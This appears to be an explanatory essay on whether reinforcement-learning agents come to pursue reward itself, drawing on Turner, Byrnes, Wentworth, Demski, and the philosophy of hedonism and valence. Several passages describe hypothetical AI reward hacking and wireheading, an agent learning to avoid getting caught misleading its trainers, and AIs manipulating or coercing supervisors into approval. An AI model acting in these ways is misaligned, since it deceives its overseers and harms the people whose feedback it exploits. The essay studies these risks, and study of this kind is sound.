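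Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. To show why training needn't produce one, he imagines someone going out for pizza with friends. She thinks that it will be fun to see them and that the pizza shop is nearby, and she lifts the slice to her mouth. The taste brings reward, which makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations. She wasn't thinking about reward, so no thought about reward was reinforced. If she had been thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate her reward circuitry, that thought would have been reinforced, and with enough repetition she might have come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner thinks this does happen to some people, and that most people have a weaker version of it. He guesses that most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza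 over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

Turner's robot example works the same way. A trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens the computations the robot just made, which were mostly about trash. The robot later learns what the button does. Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations, then asks why the robot would want to seize a button that updates its cognition. Its training hasn't strengthened any thoughts about getting updates.

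The most common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers with the comparison to evolution and reproduction from the first section. He adds that selection for reward is also selection for everything that reliably goes with it. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Agents that want the reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well, so selection alone gives no reason to expect agents that want the reward.

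Mathematical proofs show that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that brings the most reward, but the proofs need conditions that don't hold in real life. For example, the agent must try every action at least once, which would soon kill a real one. Turner observes that if the proofs applied to people, nobody could avoid becoming a drug addict. The high score of a drug on the other side of the world would spread back, place by place, to wherever a person was standing, and she would set off to get it. In reality, a person who never tries the drug never gets the update that would give it a high score.

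In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. Policy-gradient methods adjust an agent's parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and "model-free" means that the method doesn't plan with an explicit world-model. Turner has since said that the lesson applies beyond the methods the essay analysed.

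His argument works well against the idea that agents trained by reward want reward by definition. It is weaker as a forecast, because even if reward doesn't have to become the goal, it could still do so often.

### When the learner already knows about reward

The 2022 argument relied on the order of learning. Turner's robot starts out knowing nothing, so by the time it has a concept of reward, its computations about trash are already well established. This argument corresponds to the first row of the candy table.

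Developers first train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, and only then train them with rewards. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. Language models understand the concept of reward before they receive any, so in late 2025 he withdrew his argument that reward-seeking would appear too late to become a system's main goal. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because the models may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and may act it out. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser.

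His admission moves language models closer to the second row of the table, where both concepts are present from the first trial and each gains 0.5. But the concept of reward has to be active, as well as known, to gain value. A model that knows what reward is can fix a bug without processing anything about reward, just as someone who knows about dopamine can eat candy without thinking about dopamine.

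The 2022 essay also contains a remark that becomes more worrying once the concept is available early. If training covers many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thoughts about reward could gain strength from all of them, while thoughts about sonnets gain only from sonnets. The blocking equation can show how large this effect might be. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with its own concept, and that the concept of reward is active in every one. Each trial changes the score of the task's own concept and the score of "reward" by the same amount, so the score of "reward" always equals the ten task scores added together. Training settles when the two concepts present on any trial add up to 1:

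V(task) + 10 × V(task) = 1

Each task's concept therefore ends up with 1/11, or about 0.09, and "reward" ends up with 10/11, or about 0.91.

This also bears on Turner's reply to the suggestion that an early agent might think "putting trash away will lead to reward". He said that, in a room with blue walls, the agent might just as well think about making the walls blue. That was fair for a robot with one job and no concept of reward. With many tasks, blue walls drop out because most of the tasks take place elsewhere, while reward remains because the tasks have it in common. But if "doing what I was asked" is also active every time, it and "reward" end up with about 0.48 each. Broad training favours whatever the tasks share, so the result depends on which shared concept is active.

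The equation is only an analogy for training a language model, which changes billions of parameters and keeps no separate score for each concept, so the figures indicate only a direction. The same calculation can be done for people, because nearly every kind of reward they get comes with feeling good. It suggests that the weak drive may be stronger than the candy example implies. Experiments on language models, covered in a later section, are better evidence of what these models pursue.

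### Planners that do aim at reward

Turner considers only model-free methods, which leaves out agents that plan, as people do. In *Why do you think that a model-based approach will outperform a model-free approach?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that model-based algorithms do optimise the reward. A planner can change its behaviour after a single reward, or after reading a sign, whereas an agent that acts from habit would need many attempts to unlearn the old behaviour.

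Gwern's favourite example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. It searches through possible moves and uses a trained evaluator to score the positions where the search stops. Gwern regards the evaluator as a set of shortcuts. If the program could search deeply enough, every line of play would end in an actual win or loss, and the evaluator's mistakes would no longer affect its choices. It would give up pieces whenever that improved its chance of winning, however highly its evaluator had rated them. Turner replies that AlphaZero relies heavily on its evaluator, so the program as a whole needn't aim at the reward. But he accepts that an agent that mostly searches on reward directly does optimise it. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward-maximiser, which he considers too inefficient to resemble any real agent.

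Byrnes's answer is that a planner can't always look up how much reward an imagined outcome would bring. It can use the rules of Go to determine who has won an imaginary game, but it has no rule for calculating the reward from a new kind of microscope that somebody has only half thought of. The planner therefore has to use its learned score, which can differ from the reward it would actually get.

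This seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an agent can also learn to predict its rewards, as the model-based agent in Byrnes's 2021 post does. The answer depends on which prediction the agent plans with. Byrnes's world-model predicts that cocaine would be intensely rewarding, but his learned score for it is roughly neutral. If he planned with the world-model's prediction of reward, reading about cocaine would be enough to make him want it. People don't seem to work this way most of the time. But an engineer could build a machine that does, and neither blocking nor the pizza example gives any reason to expect that machine to leave its reward signal alone.

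Gwern also doubts that the restriction to model-free training helps. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the reward sometimes moves to the other lever. If the left lever is rewarded first, a network with no memory learns to pull it, and after the reward moves, it keeps pulling left until more training slowly undoes the habit. A network that sees its own history of rewards can learn to switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls, with no further change to its parameters. So a training method that does no planning can still produce a network that tracks reward.

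The example shows that a trained network can follow reward where a habit would fail, but not that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so finishing the task and getting the reward always happen together.

Seth Herd, who has researched dopamine and human decision-making, applies the objection to people. He thinks people do optimise for reward but are bad at it. They estimate the total reward by imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging how good each one seems. On his account, the sister turns down the drug because the thought of her brother going without treatment is vivid and unpleasant enough to outweigh everything else. A more capable agent in her place would make a better estimate, notice that she would feel wonderful throughout, and take the drug.

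On the guide reading, she isn't making a mistake, because she was never trying to estimate her future reward. The two views predict different things. If Herd is right, people should become more willing to take the drug as they think more clearly about it. One of his critics replies that many clear-headed people give up their own pleasure when it conflicts with what they value most, and that even a correlation between intelligence and hedonism wouldn't mean that everyone aims at reward. Herd isn't sure how to test this.

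### Learning for too long and stopping too soon

Byrnes has a different worry, which he calls over-sculpting and which applies even to agents that start with the values their designers intended. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes an agent with two learning processes. One keeps improving its world-model, while the other keeps adjusting its desires to match its reward function, the rule that determines what gets rewarded. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the agent's desires match the rule, including any flaws in it. If human approval is part of the reward function, an agent could end up wanting to force people to approve, for instance by kidnapping their families.

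This is compatible with "finders keepers" because blocking only lasts until the next surprise. In an example that Byrnes discusses elsewhere, a robot gets a reward of 1 whenever somebody presses a red button on the wall, and a wire runs from the button into the wall. The robot values the button. It may know that buttons have wires, but as long as the button and wire work together, there is no prediction error and the wire gains no value. If the robot then accidentally shorts the wire without touching the button, it gets a reward of 1 when it expected none. At a learning rate of 0.5, the wire's value rises by 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to short it again.

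A commenter suspects that a slightly smarter robot would want to short the wire without first doing it by accident, because it would work out for itself that the reward comes through the wire. Byrnes replies that the robot could understand the wire without wanting to short it. Until it has tried, its old score still guides its choices, and by that score, shorting the wire would damage the best thing in the world. He accepts that the robot would be addicted after one try.

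One response would be to switch off the second process once the agent has good desires. The agent needs to learn for a while first, because its scores start out random. Statisticians often stop training early in a similar way, because models tend to learn the general pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that desires work like this. If trainers penalise an agent when they catch it misleading them, it could learn either not to mislead people or not to get caught. He thinks that neither is clearly simpler, and that the agent would probably learn not to get caught first, because getting caught is directly connected to somebody's visible annoyance. If so, stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

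He is more interested in blocking some updates and allowing others, and thinks people already do this. He has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them. He thinks the brain does something similar with compassion, without any deliberate choice. He imagines a button that would get his spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect him. He wouldn't press it, because the mere thought of their suffering is unpleasant. He hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are physically present, and stops updating what it has learned when they aren't. Otherwise, people would gradually learn that they can harm someone who isn't there without consequences for themselves.

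A commenter on the post objects that for most of history people saw slaves suffering every day and had no problem with it, so much of the compassion that Byrnes attributes to instinct must come from culture and reasoning. This is a serious challenge to his account of compassion, but it matters less for his more general point, because values learned from culture could also wear away if every unpunished betrayal weakened them.

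Stopping the updates also has drawbacks, which Byrnes calls the perils of under-sculpting. He considers path-dependence the minor one. Which desires get locked in depends on which came first, and that may depend on accidents of training. In the candy table example, the same rewards left the child with very different desires. Path-dependence makes it hard to predict what an agent will want, whereas if an agent is known to maximise its reward function, people can at least study the function.

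The main danger is that concepts change. Suppose designers give an agent a strong and permanent desire for "human flourishing". The concept is a loose set of associations, and a new technology might fit some of them and violate others. People judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing by picturing it in different ways and noticing whether it seems good to them, so their innate reactions keep shaping the concept. An agent without those reactions has only the old associations. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

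A commenter doubts that the problem is so bad, arguing that current language models can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions absorbed from human writing. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those cases aren't really unfamiliar. He thinks truly new cases will come up, just as the modern world would be new to an ancient Egyptian. He expects the resulting failures to be blatant, but admits that he has no crisp argument for this.

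## What makes a value about an object and not about the state that registers it?

Byrnes worries that an agent's concept of human flourishing could change, which assumes that the agent's desire was about human flourishing to begin with. Psychological hedonists question the same assumption about people. They hold that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. If they are right, the sister wants her brother to recover because his recovery will bring her relief. This is the same as the payoff reading, except that she wants a feeling instead of a score.

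### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, gave the best-known argument against hedonism in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He argued that people enjoy eating food but wouldn't enjoy swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of eating therefore depends on an earlier desire for the food itself, and people who wanted only pleasure would have very few ways to get it.

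Suppose the hospital phones the sister to say that her brother's fever has broken, and she feels enormous relief. The same news about the stranger in the next bed would barely have affected her. The obvious difference is that she already wanted her brother to get better. If the relief came from that desire, it seems odd to say that she wanted him to get better for the sake of the relief.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, reply in *Unto Others* (1998) that Butler's argument doesn't refute hedonism. Butler describes how a desire for food leads to eating and then to pleasure, but hedonism is a claim about where the desire comes from. A hedonist can accept Butler's description and add an earlier step, in which the person wants pleasure, believes that food will bring it, and so wants food. Someone who needs her car keys to drive to the shop for chocolate really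 does want the keys, and is pleased to find them, even though she wants them only as a means.

Butler's premise also has exceptions. A person can enjoy the smell of violets through an open window without having wanted to smell anything, and newborns enjoy sugar the first time they taste it. These cases help the hedonist, who needs to explain how the sister came to expect relief from good news about her brother. If the first good news pleased her because she already wanted him to be well, she had a desire that didn't come from wanting pleasure. But if it pleased her the way sugar pleases a baby, she didn't need an earlier desire.

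That still doesn't show that the hedonist's extra step takes place. An innate reaction can raise the score of whatever the person is thinking about, as in the previous section. The sister could come to want her brother to be well in this way without ever thinking that his recovery would make her feel better. Butler's argument leaves both possibilities open. But it does show that pleasure at an outcome is often evidence that the person wanted the outcome, so the pleasure can't by itself be evidence that she wanted only pleasure.

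Sober and Wilson think evolution gives a better argument. They compare a parent who cares only about her own feelings with one who also cares about her child for its own sake. The first parent helps only if believing that her child is in danger distresses her and helping is the best way to end the distress. The second has an additional, more direct reason to help, so she should be more reliable, and natural selection should have favoured her. This is plausible but far from conclusive, because selection could instead have made the distress stronger. The first parent is most likely to fail her child when she can relieve her distress without helping, for example with a sedative, and sedatives were scarce for most of human evolution.

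### Recruiting an indicator

The American philosopher Fred Dretske approached the question by asking how a brain state could affect behaviour because of what it is about. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he points out that a soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she is singing has nothing to do with the shattering. If brain states move muscles the way the note shatters the glass, what they are about might make no difference to behaviour.

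His answer begins with indication. The needle of a working fuel gauge indicates how much fuel is in the tank, because its position depends on the amount of fuel. Suppose an animal has an internal state C that similarly occurs only when some condition F holds, such as the presence of ripe fruit. At first, C has no particular effect on what the animal does. Then the animal happens to make a movement M, such as reaching, and gets a reward only when F holds. Learning strengthens the connection between C and M until C causes M.

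Learning could have connected many other brain states to reaching. It selected C because C occurs when fruit is present, and reaching is rewarded only then. So C now controls the movement because it indicates fruit. Dretske says that learning has recruited C as a cause of M, and that C has thereby gained the function of indicating F. From then on, C can be mistaken. If wax fruit sets it off, C still has the function of indicating fruit but performs it badly.

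Dretske uses a thermostat to separate two kinds of cause. When a room cools, a metal strip bends, closes a circuit and starts the furnace. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause explains why the bending strip starts the furnace and not the doorbell. An electrician wired it that way because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. In an animal, learning connects an internal state to a movement because of what that state indicates, as the electrician did with the strip and the furnace.

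A thermostat is a helpful model of a score that works as a tool. Its metal strip controls the furnace only because the strip's shape depends on the temperature of the room. Holding a match under the strip would straighten it but break that dependence, and the furnace would stay off while the room got colder. The purpose of a thermostat isn't to keep the strip straight. The drug would disrupt the sister's score in the same way. Dretske's account also explains what is wrong with the doctored reports. They put her into a state whose function is to indicate her brother's recovery when he hasn't recovered, so she is mistaken about the thing she cares about, however good she feels.

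The purpose for which a mechanism evolved need not be its owner's purpose, as discussed in the first section. Dretske's account partly avoids this problem because it relies on what an individual learns during her own life. He excludes instincts because he thinks natural selection explains why animals with a certain wiring exist, but not why a particular animal is wired that way.

A more serious difficulty is that many things happen together during learning. When the sister's brother improves, a doctor phones, she comes to believe that he is better, and a reward signal arrives. An internal state that occurs on these occasions could indicate any of these events. Dretske can rule out some candidates because she gets the news in different ways. She may hear it from a doctor, read it in a letter or see the colour in her brother's face. These occasions share no single sight or sound, but they all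 include his improvement, her belief that he is improving and the reward that follows, so the variety cannot show which of these three the state indicates.

The learned score makes this problem worse. The learning rule in the second section trains it to predict reward, so by Dretske's standard the score seems to be about reward. His account works better for the sister's concept of her brother's recovery, which is part of her world-model and changes with the evidence about him. Perhaps the concept is about his recovery while the score attached to it is a prediction of reward. That wouldn't make reward her goal, since predicting something isn't the same as wanting it. But then we can't tell from recruitment alone whether she wants his recovery or the reward.

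Dretske also argues that thirst is a desire for water because it is the state that makes water reinforcing. A hedonist could object that water's effect on the animal's brain reinforces its behaviour, rather than the water itself. The disagreement about the sister then recurs as one about what reinforces the behaviour.

### Is pleasantness a description or a command?

Philosophers who study feelings have a similar dispute about valence, by which they mean the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. (Byrnes uses the word for the brain's overall evaluation of a thought, whether or not the person feels anything.) These philosophers disagree about whether the pleasantness of the sister's relief is about her brother or about the relief itself.

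In *On Valence* (2023), Peter Carruthers defends evaluativism, the view that a pleasant experience represents its object as good and an unpleasant one represents its object as bad. The representation doesn't require a concept of goodness. He compares it to an impression of number, because people and many animals can tell that one group is larger than another without counting or having any concept of number. When the sister pictures her brother at home, the pleasantness of the thought represents his being at home as good.

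Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward defend a rival view, reflexive imperativism. Barlassina explains in *Beyond good and bad* (2020) that, on this view, a pleasant experience contains the command "Get more of me!" and an unpleasant one contains "Get less of me!" The word "me" refers to the type of experience, so the command in the sister's relief is to get more relief of that type. The pleasantness of her thought is therefore not about her brother, though the thought itself may be.

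Carruthers explains why this matters for hedonism. If people base every decision on valence, and valence is a command to get certain experiences, then people make every decision in order to have those experiences.

His main argument for evaluativism builds on theories like Dretske's. Pleasantness rises and falls with the brain's innate and learned reactions to things, so it carries information about what is good or bad for the animal. Choosing the option that seems most pleasant is useful only because of this information. If a state represents whatever it has been recruited to carry information about, then valence represents value. A command then adds nothing to the explanation, because a person can learn by comparing the value she expected with the value she experienced, and choose by comparing the values of her options.

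The argument supports a weaker conclusion than a defender of the guide reading might want. It concerns adaptive value, meaning what has tended to help people and their ancestors survive and reproduce. Valence could therefore be about the world and still represent it in a way the person rejects, as when ice cream seems wonderful to someone who wishes it didn't. The sister's pleasure at the thought of her brother's recovery would represent his recovery as good, but not necessarily for the reasons she thinks it is good.

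Carruthers adds two empirical arguments, though neither is decisive. First, if valence were a command, he would expect to find it near the brain areas that plan movements or keep goals in mind, but the evidence places it mainly in areas such as the ventral striatum, amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex. This assumes that activity in those areas represents value, which Hayden and Niv dispute for the orbitofrontal cortex. Second, people find horrible accidents unpleasant but can't stop looking at them. If the unpleasantness were a command to get less of the experience, it should make them look away. An imperativist could answer that curiosity gives a competing command.

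The best argument on the other side starts with cases in which people clearly want to change how they feel. In a shorter essay, *Valence*, Barlassina imagines someone who eats a hot pepper and runs to the fridge for milk, even though she knows the pepper hasn't damaged her mouth. If the burning was unpleasant because it represented damage as bad, knowing that there was no damage should have removed her reason to drink the milk. Similarly, a person with a twisted ankle wants the pain to stop and the ankle to heal. If the pain is a message about the ankle, it could motivate her to care for the ankle, but it wouldn't explain why she also wants to be rid of the message.

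The person who drinks milk to relieve the burning now seems to dislike the burning itself. Evaluativism allows this, since a brain can assess its own states as well as things outside it. An evaluativist could instead compare the burning to an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. This comparison explains why the burning continues to feel bad, but it explains the milk less well, because someone who knows about the illusion doesn't try to shorten the longer-looking line.

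Carruthers answers another of Barlassina's examples in the same way. A general and a saint have saved a village, and both feel proud as the villagers cheer. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint finds hers unpleasant because she believes that a servant of God should be humble. Both feelings of pride represent their actions as good, so Barlassina argues that the pleasantness of pride can't consist in that representation. Carruthers replies that the saint also assesses her pride, and that it seems very bad to her. Barlassina anticipates this answer and objects that she should then have mixed feelings, whereas she feels no pleasure at all. But Barlassina stipulates her lack of pleasure, and it isn't obvious that a real saint would feel none.

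Moods are harder for evaluativism to explain. Barlassina describes a man who wakes up miserable although nothing in his life seems bad to him. Carruthers suggests that a depressed person looks at a blue sky, feels nothing, and finds that lack of feeling bad. If so, the unpleasantness is about the person's own state. Then even on evaluativism, the theory that connects valence most closely with the world, some but not all valence is about what is going on inside the person.

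### Imagining pizza and dying for a cause

Both philosophers think that people often make decisions by imagining the options and choosing the one that seems most pleasant, but they disagree about what people imagine. On Barlassina's account, a person choosing dinner imagines the experience of tasting pizza, whereas on the evaluativist account she imagines the pizza itself.

Barlassina cites evidence that imagining future pleasures activates brain areas involved in remembering and imagining experiences. People's current hunger also affects what food they choose for later, which makes sense if imagining eating uses the same brain systems as eating. Carruthers accepts that imagination uses sensory images but argues that the brain assesses what the images show. Someone who imagines a bear coming towards her is afraid of the bear. The effect of hunger doesn't settle the matter either, because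 hunger could make food itself seem better. In the salt experiment, for example, the rats' need for salt changed how they valued the lever that came before the salt.

Self-sacrifice is harder to explain on the view that people choose between experiences. A revolutionary who expects to die in the revolution can't look forward to enjoying life after it. In earlier work that Barlassina quotes, Carruthers argues that the revolutionary imagines the world after the revolution succeeds and finds it better than a world in which she lives and the revolution fails. Barlassina replies that such people identify with their group, and so can imagine enjoying its victory after their own deaths. He cites research finding that people who make extreme sacrifices, including insurgents and tribal warriors, have often come to feel at one with a group.

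This may be right about warriors, but many people make ordinary choices about what will happen after they die. A man with no strong sense of belonging to any group might leave money to a hospital. A hedonist could say he does it for the peace of mind he gets from signing the will, but signing it would give him little peace of mind if he didn't already care what happened to the hospital, which was Butler's point. The hedonist can again add a further step, but it is hard to see what further pleasure the man could be aiming at.

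Reflexive imperativism also has to explain why people stop imagining pizza. Imagining it is pleasant, and according to the theory, that experience commands them to get more of the same. Barlassina answers that the brain's decision system treats the real and imagined tastes as the same type of experience, but that it works on a particular problem, and more imagining doesn't solve the problem if it is what food to order.

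By the same reasoning, the sister ignores the drug when deciding how to help her brother, because it doesn't help him. If someone asked her how she would most like to feel, the drug would be a good answer. So her choice depends on which problem she is trying to solve. In thought experiments such as the experience machine, which a later section covers, people consider the feeling as an option and decide whether they want it.

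In the shorter essay, Barlassina says that most motivation to change the world doesn't depend on pleasant or unpleasant experiences, so he is not a hedonist about everything people do. For example, typing a sentence involves many commands to the fingers, and a person can be hungry enough to eat without the hunger feeling good or bad. He also describes rats with damage to part of the amygdala that refuse solutions containing more than 0.2% salt, even though their facial expressions suggest they still enjoy it. Pleasure and the motivation to pursue something can therefore occur separately.

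So the argument for hedonism depends on both the claim that valence is a command to get more or less of an experience, which Carruthers denies, and the claim that valence lies behind every decision, which Barlassina denies. Even if Barlassina is right about what makes the sister's relief pleasant, the sister could still be paying for her brother's treatment because she wants him to live. Barlassina admits that he doesn't know why valence evolved, given that so many human motives don't depend on it.

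### When a concept has nothing to refer to

Suppose that the sister does value her brother's recovery and not her relief. The value still depends on her concept of recovery, which is part of her world-model. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. In Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, the human is an idealised agent who chooses the action A that maximises

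E[u(X) | do(A)]

X stands for the things the agent cares about, and u gives the utility of each way they could be. E is the expected value, an average weighted by the probability that the agent's world-model assigns to each outcome if she takes action A. X consists mostly of latent variables, which the agent infers and doesn't observe directly. She sees light and hears sounds, and from these she infers that there are trees, cars and other people.

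Let the sister's utility be 10 if her brother is well and 0 if he isn't. By her model, he has a 40% chance of recovery without treatment and a 70% chance with it, so the treatment has an expected utility of 7. The doctored reports would later make her 95% sure that he was well, which would raise her estimate of her own utility to 9.5. But they wouldn't change his chance of recovery, so the plan to arrange them has an expected utility of 4. This is because she evaluates the plan with her present model, and her utility depends on her brother's health, not on her future beliefs about it.

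This is a precise version of the guide reading, and it allows people to value things they will never find out about. Wentworth may want someone who disappeared ten years ago to have had a happy life, although he will never learn whether they did. He can even value the happiness of people he has never thought of. A model doesn't need a separate calculation for each of them, because the agent only has to work out what her choices affect.

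The problem appears when there is nothing for X to refer to. Suppose somebody values the happiness of ghosts and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are happy. Since there are no ghosts, no fact about their happiness could make u high or low. Wentworth says that asking whether a value defined inside a world-model is "actually" satisfied outside it is a type error, a mistake about what kind of thing one is dealing with, yet people do seem to care about how things actually are.

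Her value had no object in the world, but that doesn't mean she only valued a state of her own mind. If she did, she should want her old belief back after learning that there are no ghosts. Most people in her position would more likely decide that there was nothing to worry about, or that they had cared about respect for the dead.

Dretske's account has trouble here too. It says that learning recruits a brain state because of what that state indicates, but no brain state has ever indicated a ghost. He would have to say that people build the concept of a ghost from concepts that do refer to something, such as "person" and "dead". Trees are an easier case. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different world-model could notice that trees form a recurring pattern, and that examining one tree tells you a lot about others.

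Many concepts fall between trees and ghosts, and they can change as a person learns more. At first the sister may think of her brother as simply ill or well. His doctors then explain that his symptoms could disappear while the disease remains, and that the disease could come back even if every scan is clear. Her old concept of "well" covered having no symptoms, no detectable disease and a permanent cure, because in her experience those had always occurred together. She now has to decide how much each matters. She can't work that out from her old utility function or from a better model of the illness, because the question is partly about what she wants.

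Wentworth's main concern is what this means for an AI that tries to help people. He imagines one that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks worlds low if their pictures include mass graves, but many worlds contain genocides that the pictures don't show. The AI may infer that she mainly objects to seeing mass graves in the news, and prefer worlds where the killings stay hidden.

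Asking her to rank the AI's actions would avoid the pictures, but she would have to predict what the actions would lead to, and some might not fit her concepts. Wentworth's example is asking a premodern person about genetic engineering. Watching her behaviour isn't enough either, because her choices don't show how much she values the happiness of people those choices can't affect. If the AI uses her world-model, it will share her mistakes, but if it uses a better one, her concepts may not correspond to anything in it.

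Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, describes a related difficulty in *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017). An AI's designers can't write down everything people value, so they have to refer to it indirectly, for example through a person's feedback. They want the AI to pursue what the feedback points to, but an AI that pursues good feedback itself might manipulate the person who gives it.

Demski distinguishes an easy form of this problem, wireheading, from a hard one. One remedy for wireheading is an observation-utility agent (covered in a later section), which evaluates possible futures with its present utility function. In the hard form, the utility function refers to something in the world that the agent can change, such as the opinions of its human supervisors. Evaluating futures with the present function then doesn't help, because a future in which the supervisors have been manipulated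 into approving of everything can fully satisfy that function.

When parents praise a child for being kind, they use praise to point to kindness, and the child could learn to value the praise or the kindness. Demski asks how to make an agent value what a pointer refers to and not the pointer itself. Wentworth asks what, if anything, the pointer refers to. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), warns that people who discuss the problem often have different versions of it in mind.

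### Beautiful things that nobody sees

One way to test whether a value is about an object is to imagine the object with no one to experience it. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine an extremely beautiful world and an extremely ugly one, neither of which anyone would ever see. He thought it was better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one.

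Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people about a similar value. According to Byrnes, the survey showed that some participants cared about beautiful things even if those things were deep underground where no conscious being would ever see them. The item reported in Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) is less specific: "That beautiful things continue to exist". The instructions asked participants to classify each of 60 items as something they didn't value, something they valued only for other reasons, or something they would still value if they got no other benefit from it.

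This isn't quite the same as asking about unseen beauty, because a participant might have been thinking of beautiful things that other people would enjoy. The published write-up lists the item among the values most associated with not being an effective altruist (someone in a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), but doesn't give the percentage of people who chose it.

*Intrinsic Values* (Greenberg, 2018) reports that 74% of the American sample valued their own happiness intrinsically, 69% valued the happiness of people they know, 63% valued being loved by others, and 60% valued humans being kind to each other. People therefore say they value many things besides their own feelings almost as often as they say they value their own happiness.

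How much this shows depends on whether people can tell which of their values are intrinsic. Clearer Thinking removed about 30% of the data because participants seemed to have trouble with the idea of intrinsic value, which left 215 people. Around two thirds identified at least partly as effective altruists, so they weren't typical of the public. Greenberg also warns against mistaking a pleasant reaction for an intrinsic value. For example, someone may love watching kittens play with yarn but not want to fill the universe with kittens doing so.

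A hedonist could make a similar objection to Moore. Readers have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and the beautiful one is nicer to picture. This explains how they reach their preference, but it doesn't show that the preference is about the picture. Fear of an imagined bear also depends on an image, but the person wants to avoid the bear.

Byrnes is most interested in the people who, when asked about beauty hidden underground, say they have never thought about it and need a moment. They seem to imagine the beautiful things and see how they feel about them. Their answer fits his suspicion that the brain doesn't keep terminal values separate from instrumental ones.

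## What happens when a planner searches for the highest score?

Someone who pictures beautiful things buried underground and checks how she feels about them is applying her learned score to a single imagined scene. A planner scores many imagined options and acts on whichever scores highest. This can go wrong even if nobody tampers with the evaluator or feeds it false reports, because every evaluator makes some mistakes and a search for high scores tends to find the options that the evaluator has overrated.

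### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the sister is comparing three treatments for her brother. None of them has any effect, so each is worth 0, but she doesn't know that. Her scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. The errors are as often too low as too high, so if she scored only one treatment, she would be right on average. But she picks the highest of three scores, which usually belongs to a treatment she has overrated, and that score is about 0.85 on average. With 10 treatments the average is about 1.5, with 1,000 it is 3.2, and with a million it is 4.9.

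The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Picking the highest score creates the bias, even when the evaluator is unbiased. Similarly, the fund manager with the best record out of 1,000 has probably been lucky.

The curse isn't in itself a reason to search less. Suppose the treatments do differ, and their true values also have a standard deviation of 1. Half of a high score is then due to luck, on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 treatments scores about 4.6 on average but is really worth about 2.3. The sister will be disappointed, but her brother will do much better than if she had compared only three treatments.

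Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each score towards the value expected before the evidence came in, and to move unreliable scores further. Suppose one treatment scores 4 in good trials, where errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 5 based on testimonials, where errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the true values of treatments average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the corrected scores are 3.2 for the first treatment and 1 for the second. But the correction depends on knowing how unreliable each score is. An article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, warns that a wide search will also find the options whose unreliability the planner has underestimated.

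Some errors are also much bigger than random noise. An adversarial input gets a wildly wrong score because of a weakness in the evaluator, often because somebody designed it to. For the sister, it might be a fraudulent clinic's brochure, written to appeal to desperate relatives. Suppose one option in 100,000 is a trap that scores 50 but is really worth −100. If the options she compares include a trap, she picks it.

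| Options compared | Average overrating if every option is worth 0 | Average real value of her choice if options differ and there are no traps | Chance that the options include a trap | Average real value of her choice with traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.003% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.01% | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.29 | 1% | 1.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.44 | 99.995% | −100 |

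Searching more widely helps her up to a point, even when there are traps. But if she compares a million options, she almost certainly chooses a trap. The numbers are invented, and real traps would be more common in some places than others. Still, a way of choosing that works well for a person comparing a few options could be disastrous for a planner that can compare far more.

### The "faciest" possible face

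Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compared learning human values with learning what faces look like. Some people had worried that an AI learning human values would miss something essential. Grace pointed out that programs trained on photographs had learned to produce faces with nothing important missing, so perhaps AI could learn values equally well. Nate Soares replied by considering what would happen if someone asked such a program for the "faciest" possible thing.

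One commenter thought the request was confused. The programs are generators, which turn random numbers into pictures, so the natural way to get the "faciest" face is to ask for the most probable one. The commenter did this with the generator StyleGAN2-ADA by setting all the random numbers to zero, and got a normal human face.

A second commenter answered that a planner who wants an excellent essay needs to be able to tell how good an essay is, including essays unlike any she has read. The equivalent for faces is a classifier that scores how much a picture resembles a face. Finding the most probable essay would not help her, because for a language model that would be a single word.

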